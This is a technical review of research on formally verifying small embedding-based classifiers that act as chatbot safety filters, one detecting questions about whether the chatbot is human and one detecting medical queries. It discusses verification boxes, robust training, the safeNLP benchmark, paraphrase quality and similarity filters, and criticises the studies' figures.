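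This comparison is weak because average volume is a poor guide to the size of a typical box in 30 dimensions. If 99 boxes had sides of 0.05 and one had sides of 0.118, their average volume would also be 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, because the large box accounts for nearly all of it, yet the other 99 would be only half as wide as the cubes. The cubes are all the same size, but the word boxes vary with the question, so many of the verified ones may simply have been small.

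The cluster boxes suggest that this does happen. The 250 disclosure clusters have an average volume over 600 million times that of the cubes, yet ERAN verified 0.41% of them, or about one box, and none of the cubes. Most likely, one cluster consisted of near-copies and had a small box, like the two boxes that ERAN verified in 2022. A fairer test of shape would pair each word box with a cube of the same volume around the same question.

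A box's shape could still matter independently of its volume. Under a linear rule that weights every dimension equally, the score at the worst corner depends on the sum of the box's widths, whereas the volume is their product. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all the widths are equal, so a cube is the easiest box of its volume to verify. A longer, thinner box of the same volume can be easier only if its long sides run in directions that have little effect on the classifier's score. Variants that keep a question's meaning might well differ mainly in such directions, and a box drawn around them would have the kind of precision that Casadio and colleagues describe.

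But drawing a box around variants isn't enough to give it this property. The character boxes have a slightly higher average volume than the word boxes, and Marabou verified less than half as many of them. The difference in verification rate between word and character boxes, 6.8 percentage points, is more than twice the difference between character boxes and cubes. One possible reason is that a typing error can turn a word the encoder represents well into one it represents poorly. In a later check with the same encoder, about 12% of character variants of positive disclosure sentences had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.6 or less, compared with under 1% of word variants.

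The extra variants inside the word boxes are also weak evidence that shape matters, because some of them may be the same sentences the group used to draw the boxes. "Are you a robot?" has only one verb, so negating it, changing its tense, or switching it between singular and plural each gives the same result every time. If the rules produced the same sentence for the box and for the later count, that sentence was bound to fall inside. These are 3 of the 11 types of change, so up to about a quarter of the 144,500 variants could be such repeats. The word boxes led the cubes, which had no such advantage, by only nine percentage points.

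### Robust training and extra training data

The group then retrained the classifier in two ways. The simpler one, data augmentation, adds variants to the training sentences and otherwise trains as usual. The other is robust training, which the group ran separately on cubes, character boxes and word boxes.

The table gives the percentage of disclosure regions that Marabou verified after each kind of training. The repetition boxes are character boxes whose variants all come from repeating a letter.

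| Training | Cubes, radius 0.05 | Word boxes | Character boxes | Repetition boxes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79% | 11.69% | 4.88% | 9.46% | 93.57% |
| Character variants added | 0.72% | 13.90% | 8.49% | 15.50% | 93.20% |
| Word variants added | 0.24% | 11.30% | 3.87% | 8.84% | 94.59% |
| Robust, on cubes | 18.46% | 41.93% | 21.99% | 32.83% | 92.24% |
| Robust, on character boxes | 7.37% | 41.93% | 30.41% | 45.87% | 92.51% |
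| Robust, on word boxes | 12.17% | 45.12% | 25.82% | 37.45% | 92.37% |

Robust training raised the share of word boxes that Marabou verified from 11.69% to as much as 45.12%, or about 1,300 boxes. The highest share for any set of disclosure boxes drawn around variants was 45.87%, for the repetition boxes. The medical classifier started with a higher share and also improved.

Casadio and colleagues write that adding variants to the training data lowers verifiability. ERAN's results for word boxes support this, falling from 1.80% to 0.24% with either kind of variant. In Marabou's results, adding word variants slightly reduced most figures, but adding character variants increased them for every set of boxes drawn around variants. Marabou therefore proved the classifier trained on character variants right on more word boxes than the ordinary classifier, while ERAN proved it right on fewer. Training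 on character variants seems to have made the classifier more reliable inside the boxes but harder to approximate.

Extra sentences help so little because a box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and the word variants provide only six new points. The group added variants of positive sentences only, so positive examples outnumbered negative ones by six or seven to one. This imbalance should favour the positive label, but it still didn't bring the large gains of robust training.

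High verifiability can also have a trivial cause. These boxes all require the positive label, so a useless classifier that called everything positive would pass on every one. The accuracy column shows that robust training did not produce such a classifier. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, or 11 to 14 additional mistakes on the 1,020 test sentences. It could still have pushed the boundary into empty space around the negative sentences, a change that accuracy on a list of sentences would not measure.

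### What the classifier learned from boxes and from cubes

In the introduction to the 2025 study, Casadio and colleagues ask whether more examples or searching ordinary cubes would be enough to explain why robust training works, or whether the boxes based on meaning play the key role. They choose the last explanation, but the table supports a weaker claim.

Training on plain cubes, with no variants, raised the figure for word boxes from 11.69% to 41.93%. Training on the word boxes added another 3.2 percentage points, so about nine tenths of the improvement required no knowledge of how people misspell or rearrange a question. For character boxes, training on cubes raised the figure from 4.88% to 21.99%, about two thirds of the improvement achieved by the best result, 30.41%.

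The boxes have some effect. On each set of regions in the table, training on regions of the same general kind gave the best result: cubes for cubes, word boxes for word boxes, and character boxes for character and repetition boxes. So it helps to know which changes to expect. But later in the study, the authors say no single kind of region was best for training, and they attribute the general improvement to the regions' similar volumes.

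The word boxes were easier to verify than the cubes regardless of how the classifier was trained. Even the classifier trained on cubes was verified on 41.93% of the word boxes and only 18.46% of the cubes, so training alone doesn't explain the difference. The size of the boxes may still explain it, because retraining didn't change them.

Robust training did little to help ERAN verify the large regions. The researchers trained separate classifiers on the class-wide box and on each set of cluster boxes, but ERAN still verified none of the class-wide boxes and at most 1.33% of any set of disclosure clusters, the same maximum as with ordinary training. For the smallest cubes, robust training raised the share ERAN verified from 88.67% to 98.22% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but the cubes remained as empty as before.

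### How many variants lie in a verified box

The 47.67% for word boxes covers variants in all word boxes, including those that the verifiers could not verify. Casadio and colleagues state that generalisability stays the same after robust training, even though the share of verified word boxes nearly quadrupled. This is possible only because the figure does not depend on verification. In their discussion, however, they describe the 47.67% as the contents of verified boxes, which makes the guarantee sound much broader than it was.

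These experiments don't include the most important figure, the share of variants inside verified boxes. A rough estimate is possible if verified boxes hold as many variants on average as unverified ones. For word boxes and the ordinary classifier, this gives 11.69% of 47.67%, or about 5.6% of all variants. With the best robust training, it gives about 21.5%. The true share could be lower, because small boxes are easier to verify and tend to hold fewer variants. It could also be higher, because boxes around near-copies of a question overlap, and a variant counts if any box containing it is verified.

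On the same assumption, the cubes of radius 0.05 would cover about 7% of the variants after training on cubes. The smallest cubes would cover less than 2%, even if ERAN verified every one. The group therefore seems right in its main practical claim that combining boxes around variants with robust training eases the trade-off, though how much the shape contributes remains uncertain.

All of these percentages refer to altered copies of questions that the group had already used to draw the boxes. A misspelled question such as "Are you a ronot?" might land in a verified box, but the experiments did not measure how often a new question would, for example one about whether there is a person at the other end. The group drew the disclosure boxes from misspellings and changed words alone, and added full rephrasings only in its later experiments.

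## The medical-query classifier and the public benchmark that followed

The medical-query and disclosure classifiers have the same encoder and size, and their test accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Marabou verified about two thirds of the character boxes around medical queries but only about one in twenty of those around disclosure questions. Much of this difference probably comes from the data.

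### Questions from Reddit, graded for danger

For *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) collected English questions from Reddit. The medical ones come from AskDocs, a forum where health professionals answer many of the posts. Because people write short messages to chatbots, the researchers used only the post titles, which average 11 words or word pieces. They dropped posts with pictures or links, picked out questions with a classifier and removed the remaining non-questions by hand, which left 1,417 queries.

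For the non-medical class, they put randomly selected Reddit posts through the same process and kept 1,500. They did not look for non-medical sentences that resemble medical queries, whereas Gros and colleagues had searched for negative sentences that share words with "Are you a robot?".

A nurse practitioner from the Scottish health service graded the medical queries as non-serious, serious or critical. A question about whether hot dogs or cocaine are worse for you was non-serious, and "Help with a mole" was serious. A question from someone who almost blacked out on standing up, and then had a headache for hours, was critical. The nurse also graded chatbots' answers, and the two grades together give a risk level. A diagnosis is level II in reply to a non-serious query and level IV, the highest, in reply to a critical one. Developers could use these levels to limit a general assistant to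 low-risk answers and give a specialist medical chatbot more freedom.

Crowdworkers also labelled some of the queries, with three workers per query. Abercrombie and Rieser measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Between the crowdworkers' combined labels and the nurse's, alpha was 0.86 for whether a query was medical, but only 0.58 for its grade.

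A BERT-based classifier had the same difficulty with grades. It found 97% of the medical queries when it only had to separate them from non-medical ones, but when it had to grade queries, it never assigned "serious" or "critical". Across its five test runs, it labeled 89 of the 90 serious or critical queries non-serious and the other one non-medical. It wrongly graded "Feeling I might faint at any moment" as non-serious.

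### A proof about topic, not danger

Casadio and colleagues merged the three grades into one positive label because there were so few serious and critical queries. A proof for a region around a critical query therefore establishes that the classifier will recognise a medical topic there, but not that it will recognise an emergency.

Merging the severity grades may matter little for a filter that blocks every medical query. The grading classifier misclassified only one of the 90 serious or critical queries as non-medical, compared with 36 of the 607 non-serious ones, so the dangerous queries were, if anything, easier to recognise as medical. But a chatbot that is allowed to give general health information and must send emergencies elsewhere needs the severity grade, which the verified classifier does not provide.

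The group drew its regions around 989 medical queries. These appear to be the medical part of a training set, since together with the 1,052 non-medical sentences they make up 70% of the dataset. If serious and critical queries are as common here as in the BERT tests, about 130 of the 989 are serious or critical. The study does not report a separate verification result for these, so most of them could be unverified even if the overall percentage is high. Casadio and colleagues suggest building a future filter from serious and critical queries alone.

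### Results before and after robust training

The character variants follow the same five rules as before. Instead of word boxes, the group drew boxes around paraphrases from Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of related sentences. Polyjuice generates counterfactuals, sentences that differ from the original in some chosen respect, so a paraphrase may not mean quite the same thing. That matters less here than for disclosure, because a variant's label is correct as long as the variant is still medical.

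The table gives the percentage of medical regions that Marabou verified. The repetition boxes enclose variants with a repeated letter.

| Training | Cubes, radius 0.05 | Character boxes | Repetition boxes | Polyjuice boxes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.96% | 64.03% | 66.83% | 61.57% | 94.49% |
| Character variants added | 1.14% | 37.05% | 42.47% | 49.65% | 93.46% |
| Polyjuice variants added | 5.77% | 39.00% | 44.22% | 38.22% | 93.19% |
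| Robust, on cubes | 62.57% | 79.32% | 80.21% | 66.22% | 95.04% |
| Robust, on character boxes | 51.70% | 77.59% | 77.98% | 76.58% | 95.09% |
| Robust, on Polyjuice boxes | 57.45% | 81.94% | 83.48% | 82.24% | 93.49% |

Before robust training, Marabou verified between 61.57% and 66.83% of the boxes in each set drawn around variants. After robust training, the best result was 83.48%. Adding variants to the training data lowered the percentage verified in every set. With character variants added, accuracy on the training sentences rose from 96.32% to 99.08%, while test accuracy fell. The classifier may have fitted those variants too closely and become less regular in the space between them.

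The Polyjuice column gives better evidence that the choice of training region matters than the disclosure results do. For disclosure questions, training on plain cubes gave about nine tenths of the improvement on word boxes. For medical queries, training on cubes raised the figure for Polyjuice boxes by less than five percentage points, while training on character boxes raised it by 15 and training on Polyjuice boxes by nearly 21. The character boxes have a slightly smaller average volume than the cubes, so size doesn't obviously explain their advantage.

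However, much of this depends on one number, the cube-trained classifier's 66.22%. That is 13 points below its result on character boxes, whereas the other two robustly trained classifiers did about equally well on both kinds of box. ERAN also ranked the classifiers differently, verifying 59.76% of the Polyjuice boxes for the cube-trained classifier and 57.36% for the one trained on Polyjuice boxes.

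Coverage was low despite high verifiability. The Polyjuice boxes contain 3,222 of the 11,209 medical variants, or 28.74%, only 28 more than the cubes contain, although the boxes' average volume is about 200 times as large (cubes of equal volume would be about a fifth wider). If verified boxes hold as many variants on average as the others, the best training puts about 82% of 28.74%, or 23.6%, of the variants inside a verified box. The same estimate for disclosure questions was 21.5%, although their verifiability was barely half as high. One likely reason is that disclosure questions are often near-copies of each other, so a variant that misses its own box can land in a neighbour's. Medical queries concern many different complaints, so their variants have fewer neighbouring boxes to land in.

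### Why medical queries were easier to verify

The cubes allow the cleanest comparison between the two datasets because they are the same size in both and involve no variants. The overall scale of the data is also similar. The box around all the training sentences has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.69 for the medical set and 0.72 for the disclosure set. With ordinary training, Marabou verified 37.96% of the medical cubes and 1.79% of the disclosure cubes.

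Nor does accuracy explain it, because accuracy and verifiability measure different things. Take a linear rule that answers "positive" when the score w·x + b is above zero. Within a cube of radius r around a sentence x, the lowest score is

w·x + b − r(|w₁| + … + |w_m|).

The rule classifies the sentence correctly if its score is above zero, but a verifier can prove the cube only if the score is above r(|w₁| + … + |w_m|). Suppose this threshold is 0.3. If three positive sentences score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the rule classifies all of them correctly and two of the cubes are provable. If they score 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule still classifies all three correctly, but none of the cubes is provable. The real classifiers are not linear, but the large gap in verifiability suggests that medical queries lie further from the classifier's boundary than disclosure questions do.

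The choice of negative sentences is the most plausible reason. A disclosure classifier has to separate "are you a robot?" from "are you a doctor?", which differ by one word. Few random Reddit posts are that close to a medical query, so the medical classifier can leave a wide margin. Two experiments would test this explanation: training a disclosure classifier on random negative sentences alone, and adding harder negatives to the medical set, such as questions about a sick houseplant or the plot of a hospital drama. A deployed filter would receive many sentences like these. The study includes neither experiment. If harder negatives lowered the medical figures, part of the 83.48% would reflect an easy dataset.

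Ambiguous labels could have a similar effect. The disclosure labels put "are you a nice robot?" on one side and "are you a mother?" on the other, so the boundary has to pass between many similar sentences. The line between medical and non-medical queries was clearer, judging by the agreement between the crowdworkers and the nurse. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because people often dispute the label of a sentence that resembles the other class.

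The variety of the medical queries seems a weaker explanation for why that class was easier to verify. The queries cover all of medicine, while the disclosure questions are mostly rewordings of one question, and more variety might make a class harder for a small network to enclose. Variety may still help indirectly if it spreads the queries out and leaves fewer of them near the boundary.

Typing errors probably account for some of the remaining difference in the character boxes. About 4% of the medical character variants had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original, compared with 12% of the disclosure ones. A misspelled word may lower the similarity less in an 11-word title than in "Are you a robot?".

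### Four verifiers, one classifier

Casadio and colleagues also ran four verifiers on a single medical classifier, the one trained robustly on Polyjuice boxes. The last column gives their percentages as approximate numbers of regions.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Verified | Regions, of 989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.41% | 874 |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.24% | 813 |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.36% | 567 |
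| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% | 551 |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.10% | 288 |

Every row except the zonotope row uses the same classifier and the same boxes, yet verifiability for boxes ranges from 29% to 88%. Verifiability is therefore a lower bound on the share of boxes in which the classifier classifies every point correctly, and a better verifier can raise that bound without any change to the classifier.

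ERAN and CORA, as the group used them, are incomplete, and their approximations made them miss many proofs. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete, so with unlimited time they would give the same result on every box. The gap between their results means Marabou failed to verify at least 61 boxes for which a proof exists. In their review of verification methods, Casadio and colleagues credit Marabou with higher verifiability than α,β-CROWN, but their comparison found the reverse.

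The time limit matters because a complete verifier may have to check up to about a million cases when 20 ReLUs are undecided. A verifier that checks 10,000 cases a second would need 105 seconds in the worst case, so it might fail with a 20-second limit and succeed with a two-minute one. A faster computer would have the same effect as a longer limit. A percentage therefore means little without the tool, time limit and hardware used to produce it.

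The choice of verification tool can also change which classifier looks best. On the Polyjuice boxes, training on those boxes gives better results with Marabou, while training on cubes gives slightly better results with ERAN.

CORA's result nearly doubled when the group replaced boxes with zonotopes. Some of the gain may come from an easier task, since a tighter shape leaves out empty corners. The group could not repeat the test with Marabou or α,β-CROWN, which do not accept zonotopes as regions. A zonotope consists of the points c + Gλ, where c is its centre, G is a fixed matrix and every coordinate of λ lies between −1 and 1. In principle, adding this formula to the front of the classifier as an extra layer would avoid the problem, because the input region would then be a cube of λ values, which any of these tools can handle.

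### The safeNLP benchmark

In 2024 the group turned its method into safeNLP, the first language benchmark in the yearly verification competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe its two robustly trained classifiers, one for disclosure questions and one for medical queries, which are the same size as before. The group drew a box around each positive sentence and its character variants, word variants and paraphrases, this time from the language model Vicuna, then picked 1,080 boxes at random. A verifier has 20 seconds per box to prove that the classifier classifies every point in it as positive, or to find a point where it doesn't. These limits come from the competition's rules, which allow six hours per benchmark, exactly enough for 1,080 boxes at 20 seconds each.

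With a time limit of twenty seconds, startup time matters. The verifier NNV took 23.5 seconds just to start, and α,β-CROWN took 7. The organisers measured these delays and adjusted the time limits so that verifiers would not lose points for starting slowly.

Seven of the eight tools in 2024 attempted safeNLP. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,200 points, the maximum for 12 benchmarks worth 100 each, so it must have come first or tied for first on safeNLP. It settled 2,285 queries across the track. If the other 11 benchmarks were as large then as they were in 2026, they had a total of 1,307 queries, and α,β-CROWN settled at least 978 of the 1,080 in safeNLP. In that case, time rarely stopped it from settling a query. If the same was true of the Polyjuice boxes, most of the 11.59% that α,β-CROWN failed to verify contain points that the classifier gets wrong.

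Such points exist in safeNLP, even though both classifiers had gone through robust training. The tool NeVer2 ran on only four benchmarks, including safeNLP, and found 526 counterexamples. On the same assumption about sizes, the other three benchmarks had 398 queries in total, so at least 128 of the counterexamples came from safeNLP.

Some of the 2024 scores mostly reflect file-format errors. Brix and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in the wrong format, and NeuralSAT finished with zero points and CORA with 251.7.

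α,β-CROWN won again in 2025 and 2026. safeNLP was still in the main track in 2026, with the same 1,080 queries, and all 13 tools attempted it, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, the overall runner-up, is a verifier that two researchers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SobolBox, which came 12th, samples points and searches for the classifier's extreme outputs. It may report that a property holds when it finds no violation, and its author acknowledges that such an answer is not a proof.

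The competition ranks verifiers, and its scores don't measure how good the classifiers are. Because proofs and counterexamples earn equal points, a tool could get full marks on a classifier that fails in every box. Judging the classifiers would require separate counts of boxes proved, disproved and left undecided. The undecided share would show how much of the result depends on the tool.

### Counterexamples that match no sentence

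When a verifier finds a counterexample for an image classifier, a developer can view it as a picture and judge whether the mistake matters. In safeNLP, a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence, and developers cannot invert the encoder to check.

A proof covers any sentence in the box, but a counterexample doesn't show that the classifier will mislabel anything a user could type. If a sentence lies at or near the counterexample, a medical query could pass the filter and reach the chatbot. If none does, the box fails verification because of a mistake no user will encounter.

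Checking a counterexample takes care because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted points that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. If a classifier was right everywhere in a box but wrong just outside it, one tool could prove the property while another reported the outside point, and the judges could count both answers as correct. Since 2026, the point has had to lie within the exact limits. The organisers also run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a tool that claims a proof. Exact limits suit safeNLP because each limit of a box is a coordinate of some real variant, so those variants lie on the faces of the box.

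A single counterexample doesn't have to make the whole box useless. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the three sentences were at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), and the rule that y − x must exceed 0.15 failed at the empty corner (0.4, 0.5). If we cut the box at y = 0.6, y − x is never below 0.2 in the upper part, so the rule holds there. If we then cut the lower part at x = 0.3, the rule holds in its left half for the same reason. All three sentences now lie in parts with a proof, and only an eighth of the box remains without one.

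safeNLP asks for one answer per box, so it gives no credit for a partial proof like this. In 30 dimensions the number of pieces could also become very large. But some tools can already describe more of a failure than a single point. NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples in a box when an exact analysis is feasible. A developer could then embed thousands of new paraphrases and check whether any of them fall into that set. Any that did would be actual sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

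## Paraphrases written by a language model, and larger encoders

In the last experiments of their 2025 study, Casadio and colleagues drew the boxes around full rephrasings as well as typing errors and changed words. They also tried encoders more than 50 and more than 100 times as large as the first, because an encoder that represents meaning better should give boxes that fit the meaning better.

### Sixteen variants per sentence

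The group made up to 16 variants of each positive sentence: five with typing errors, six with changed words and five rephrasings from Vicuna-13B. Vicuna is a 13-billion-parameter open chatbot from 2023, made by training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared. It was one of the best open models of its time but is far weaker than the models of 2026. The group told it to rephrase the sentence five times, without saying that the sentence was addressed to a chatbot or that the new versions had to keep its label, so the prompt may have caused some of the failures below. The group counted 12,223 Vicuna variants of disclosure questions, about four per question, and 4,651 of medical queries, nearly five per query.

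A box built from more variants should be more likely to contain a new one. If the dimensions were independent, the chance would rise from about one in 5,600 with the seven points of a word box to (16/18)³⁰, or about 3%, with 17 points. However, a box must include every variant, good or bad, and one stray paraphrase can widen it in many dimensions at once.

The group embedded the variants with the 22-million-parameter encoder from the earlier experiments and two GPT-based encoders with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. A larger encoder does not increase the size of the verification problem, because the verifier checks only the small classifier.

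### Two annotators check 290 pairs

Drawing a box around variants makes sense only if the variants keep the original sentence's label. To measure how often they do, two annotators each rated 290 pairs of an original sentence and a variant. They scored similarity of meaning and grammar, and judged whether the positive label was still correct for the variant.

| Variants | Pairs | Label lost (annotator 1, annotator 2) | Unsure (annotator 1, annotator 2) |
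|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, typing errors and changed words | 110 | 0.9%, 4.5% | 10.9%, 10.0% |
| Disclosure, Vicuna | 50 | 20%, 24% | 2%, 6% |
| Medical, typing errors and changed words | 80 | 0%, 0% | 10.0%, 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 4%, 0% | 8%, 26% |

One annotator judged that 10 of the 50 Vicuna paraphrases of disclosure questions no longer fit the original label, and the other put the number at 12. With only 50 sentences, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%.

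A disclosure label can depend on a single word. One sentence in the check starts from the premise that a computer can feel emotions and ends, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" The variant reads "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators judged the two very similar in meaning but thought the label no longer fitted the variant. Changing "you" to "it" turns a question to the chatbot into one about computers in general.

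Medical labels stay correct under much clumsier rewording. Vicuna turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which is a different question but still a medical one. It rephrased "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period" and "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" Patients are unlikely to type either of these, so enclosing them makes the box larger without covering more real queries. Vicuna also added low blood sugar to a question about headaches after not eating. Such additions leave the topic label intact but could change a severity grade, and the group warns that they would matter more in a filter that used the grades.

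Failed paraphrases affect a large share of the disclosure boxes. If each Vicuna variant independently had a 20–24% chance of losing the label, 59–67% of boxes with four such variants would include at least one failure. The real share is probably lower, since failures tend to cluster around awkward questions. But any box drawn around a failed paraphrase can be verified only if the classifier labels that paraphrase positive.

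The two annotators agreed poorly on which variants had failed. Their intraclass correlation for labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean the ratings are nearly unrelated. They could have rejected nearly the same paraphrases or entirely different ones, so at least one of them rejected between 12 and 22 of the 50 Vicuna disclosure paraphrases.

The correlation of 0.29 may make the disagreement look worse than it was. Both annotators kept the label for most pairs, and when nearly all ratings are alike, a few differences can lower the correlation a lot. The form also coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If the group calculated the correlation from these codes, a "yes" against an "unsure" counted as a larger disagreement than a "yes" against a "no". Casadio and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the disclosure labels, which are ambiguous even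 for the original sentences.

### Do newer models keep the label?

Newer models write better paraphrases. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rephrase questions from standard tests of language models. Three human experts rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The experts also rated some deliberately bad paraphrases, so that the scores would not all be nearly identical. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84).

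Language models do less well when the rewording has to meet a specific requirement. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for specific kinds of change, and human annotators checked 4,452 of the results. When the models were asked to switch between active and passive voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's sentences and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. Most of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as changing other words as well, so they are weak evidence of lost meaning. When the models were asked to replace words with synonyms, the annotators agreed only slightly better than chance, mostly because they differed on what sounded natural.

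Paraphrases of medical questions have had the strictest test. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had GPT-4 write five or six paraphrases of each yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray. GPT-5-mini then kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. It kept an average of 3.5 per question and rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases built on a negation. Far more than the remaining 6.7% would still have counted as medical queries.

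*SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models used as judges often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. Such a judge might well have accepted "Baldness is upon thee!" Paraphrase quality also varies by language, which matters for a disclosure classifier that has to work outside English. In *PTEB* (2025), human raters found that 84% of French paraphrase pairs and 70% of Hausa pairs were similar enough in meaning.

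None of these studies tested the distinction between asking a chatbot what it is and asking about machines in general. A current model with a fuller prompt would probably lose fewer disclosure labels than Vicuna did. However, the two annotators disagreed partly about which sentences deserve the label, and such a model could not settle that.

### Filtering variants by cosine similarity

Checking tens of thousands of variants by hand would take too long, so Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic filter that keeps a variant only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is above 0.6. They then drew new boxes around the remaining variants and trained new classifiers on them. The table gives the share of variants the filter removed with each encoder.

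| Encoder | Disclosure, typing errors | Disclosure, Vicuna | Medical, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million parameters | 12.2% | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 9.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.0% | 18.0% | 7.4% |

The filter removed between 18% and 33% of the Vicuna disclosure paraphrases, and the annotators rejected a similar share, 20% and 24%. The study does not report whether these were the same paraphrases, although 50 of them had human labels that would have allowed a comparison. The results for typing errors suggest that the filter and the annotators often rejected different ones. With the smallest encoder, the filter removed 12.2% of the variants with typing errors, whereas the annotators thought that only 0.9% and 4.5% of the typing errors and changed words together had lost the label. Most of the misspelled questions that the filter removed were therefore probably valid.

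More seriously, the filter and the boxes depend on the same encoder, so the filter cannot catch the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder wrongly places "Do you enjoy talking to people?" next to "Are you a person?", their similarity is high and the filter keeps the wrong sentence. If it wrongly places a misspelled question far from the original, the filter discards a good variant and the box shrinks away from it. Choosing another encoder changes the verdicts without showing which are right. The smallest and largest encoders differ by 15 percentage points on the Vicuna disclosure paraphrases.

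The filter also makes verification easier, whether or not it removes the right sentences. It discards the points furthest in direction from the original, which are often the ones that stretch the box. In the study, the boxes' volume fell by several orders of magnitude after filtering. A rise in verifiability therefore isn't evidence that the filter removed sentences with the wrong meaning.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of classifiers that screen chatbot answers for safety, similarly uses one language model both to write paraphrases and to judge whether they are equivalent. The study tested the judge on sentence pairs that people had rated, and the judge was right about over 90% of the pairs it accepted as highly similar. The study also added paraphrases that people had written and checked. Chataigner and colleagues chose their similarity cut-off, 0.75, by comparing different values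 with human judgements. Casadio and colleagues had the labels for a small test of this kind but do not explain how they chose their cut-off of 0.6.

The group also measured how many words each Vicuna variant shares with its original, a check that needs no encoder. The unfiltered figures look wrong. On average, 50% of the single words in a disclosure variant matched the original, but 55.7% of the pairs of adjacent words did, even though a pair can match only if both of its words do. This makes it hard to tell what the filter removed. All three encoders also kept about 12.5% of the word variants of negative disclosure sentences, compared with about 99% for positive ones. Deleting or repeating a word should not have such different effects, so the group may have compared the negative variants with the wrong originals. That error would not affect the boxes, which enclose only positive variants.

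### Near-identical sentences with different meanings

A cut-off of 0.6 is also too low to catch most small edits that reverse a meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten text keeps its original meaning. One system in use had this cut-off and caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. The lowest similarity among them was 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction gave a similarity of 0.9608.

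The encoder in that system differs from the three here, and the test sets are small. Some encoders in the audit did much better at separating reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same number of words with the original. But the best cut-off changed with the amount of shared wording, which the software did not measure. None of the five cut-offs that Frias took from existing software and vendors' advice reached a balanced accuracy above 70% with any encoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

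Larger encoders don't necessarily help. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested encoders on pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. "Is the robot replacing a person?" and "Is a person replacing the robot?" would be a pair with different meanings. Each encoder's score was the chance that it gives a pair with the same meaning a higher similarity than a pair with different meanings, so guessing scores 0.5. Typical encoders, including one from the same MiniLM family as the smallest encoder here, scored between 0.55 and 0.65. An encoder with 7 billion parameters scored 0.613.

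When a language model was given both sentences together, a simple classifier trained on its internal state scored between 0.90 and 0.96 for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests a better filter, in which a model takes each variant and its original together instead of comparing their separate embeddings. However, some ready-made models that also take both sentences together scored no better than the encoders, so joint input is not enough by itself. Deng also retrained MiniLM on such pairs, which raised its score to 0.871 but made it much worse at rating the similarity of ordinary sentences.

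These results concern cosine similarity. The disclosure classifier has an easier task than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it only has to decide whether a sentence asks what the chatbot is, and training can teach it to use whatever part of the embedding helps. A filter could target this distinction directly. Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, had language models write training examples for classifiers that recognise what a user wants, then rewrite any that were more similar to another category than to the intended one. A similar filter here would compare each variant with negative sentences as well as with its own original. It would still rely on an encoder, but it would test whether a variant has moved into the wrong category, which is the relevant error for the classifier.

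### The cost of robust training

The classifiers gained little from larger encoders. After ordinary training, the disclosure classifier with the smallest encoder found 91.29% of the positive test sentences, compared with about 87% for each of the larger ones. The smallest encoder was also best for medical queries. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the smallest encoder belongs to the BERT family and the others to the GPT family.

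The encoders differed much more after robust training on the new boxes. Recall is the share of positive sentences that the classifier labels positive, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct. A footnote in the study swaps these definitions, but the figures fit the standard ones. Robust training on positive boxes pushes a classifier towards the positive label, so it should miss fewer questions and raise more false alarms. Under the footnote's definitions, the classifier with the largest encoder would instead have started to miss about 40% of the questions.

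The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall for a test set with 510 positive and 510 negative sentences. The bottom row is a hypothetical classifier that ignores its input.

| Encoder | Training | Precision | Recall | Questions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | Ordinary | 95.68% | 91.29% | 44 | 21 |
| 22 million | Robust | 84.97% | 98.63% | 7 | 89 |
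| 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 96.20% | 87.25% | 65 | 18 |
| 1.3 billion | Robust | 63.03% | 99.80% | 1 | 299 |
| 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 96.74% | 87.29% | 65 | 15 |
| 2.7 billion | Robust | 60.18% | 99.80% | 1 | 337 |
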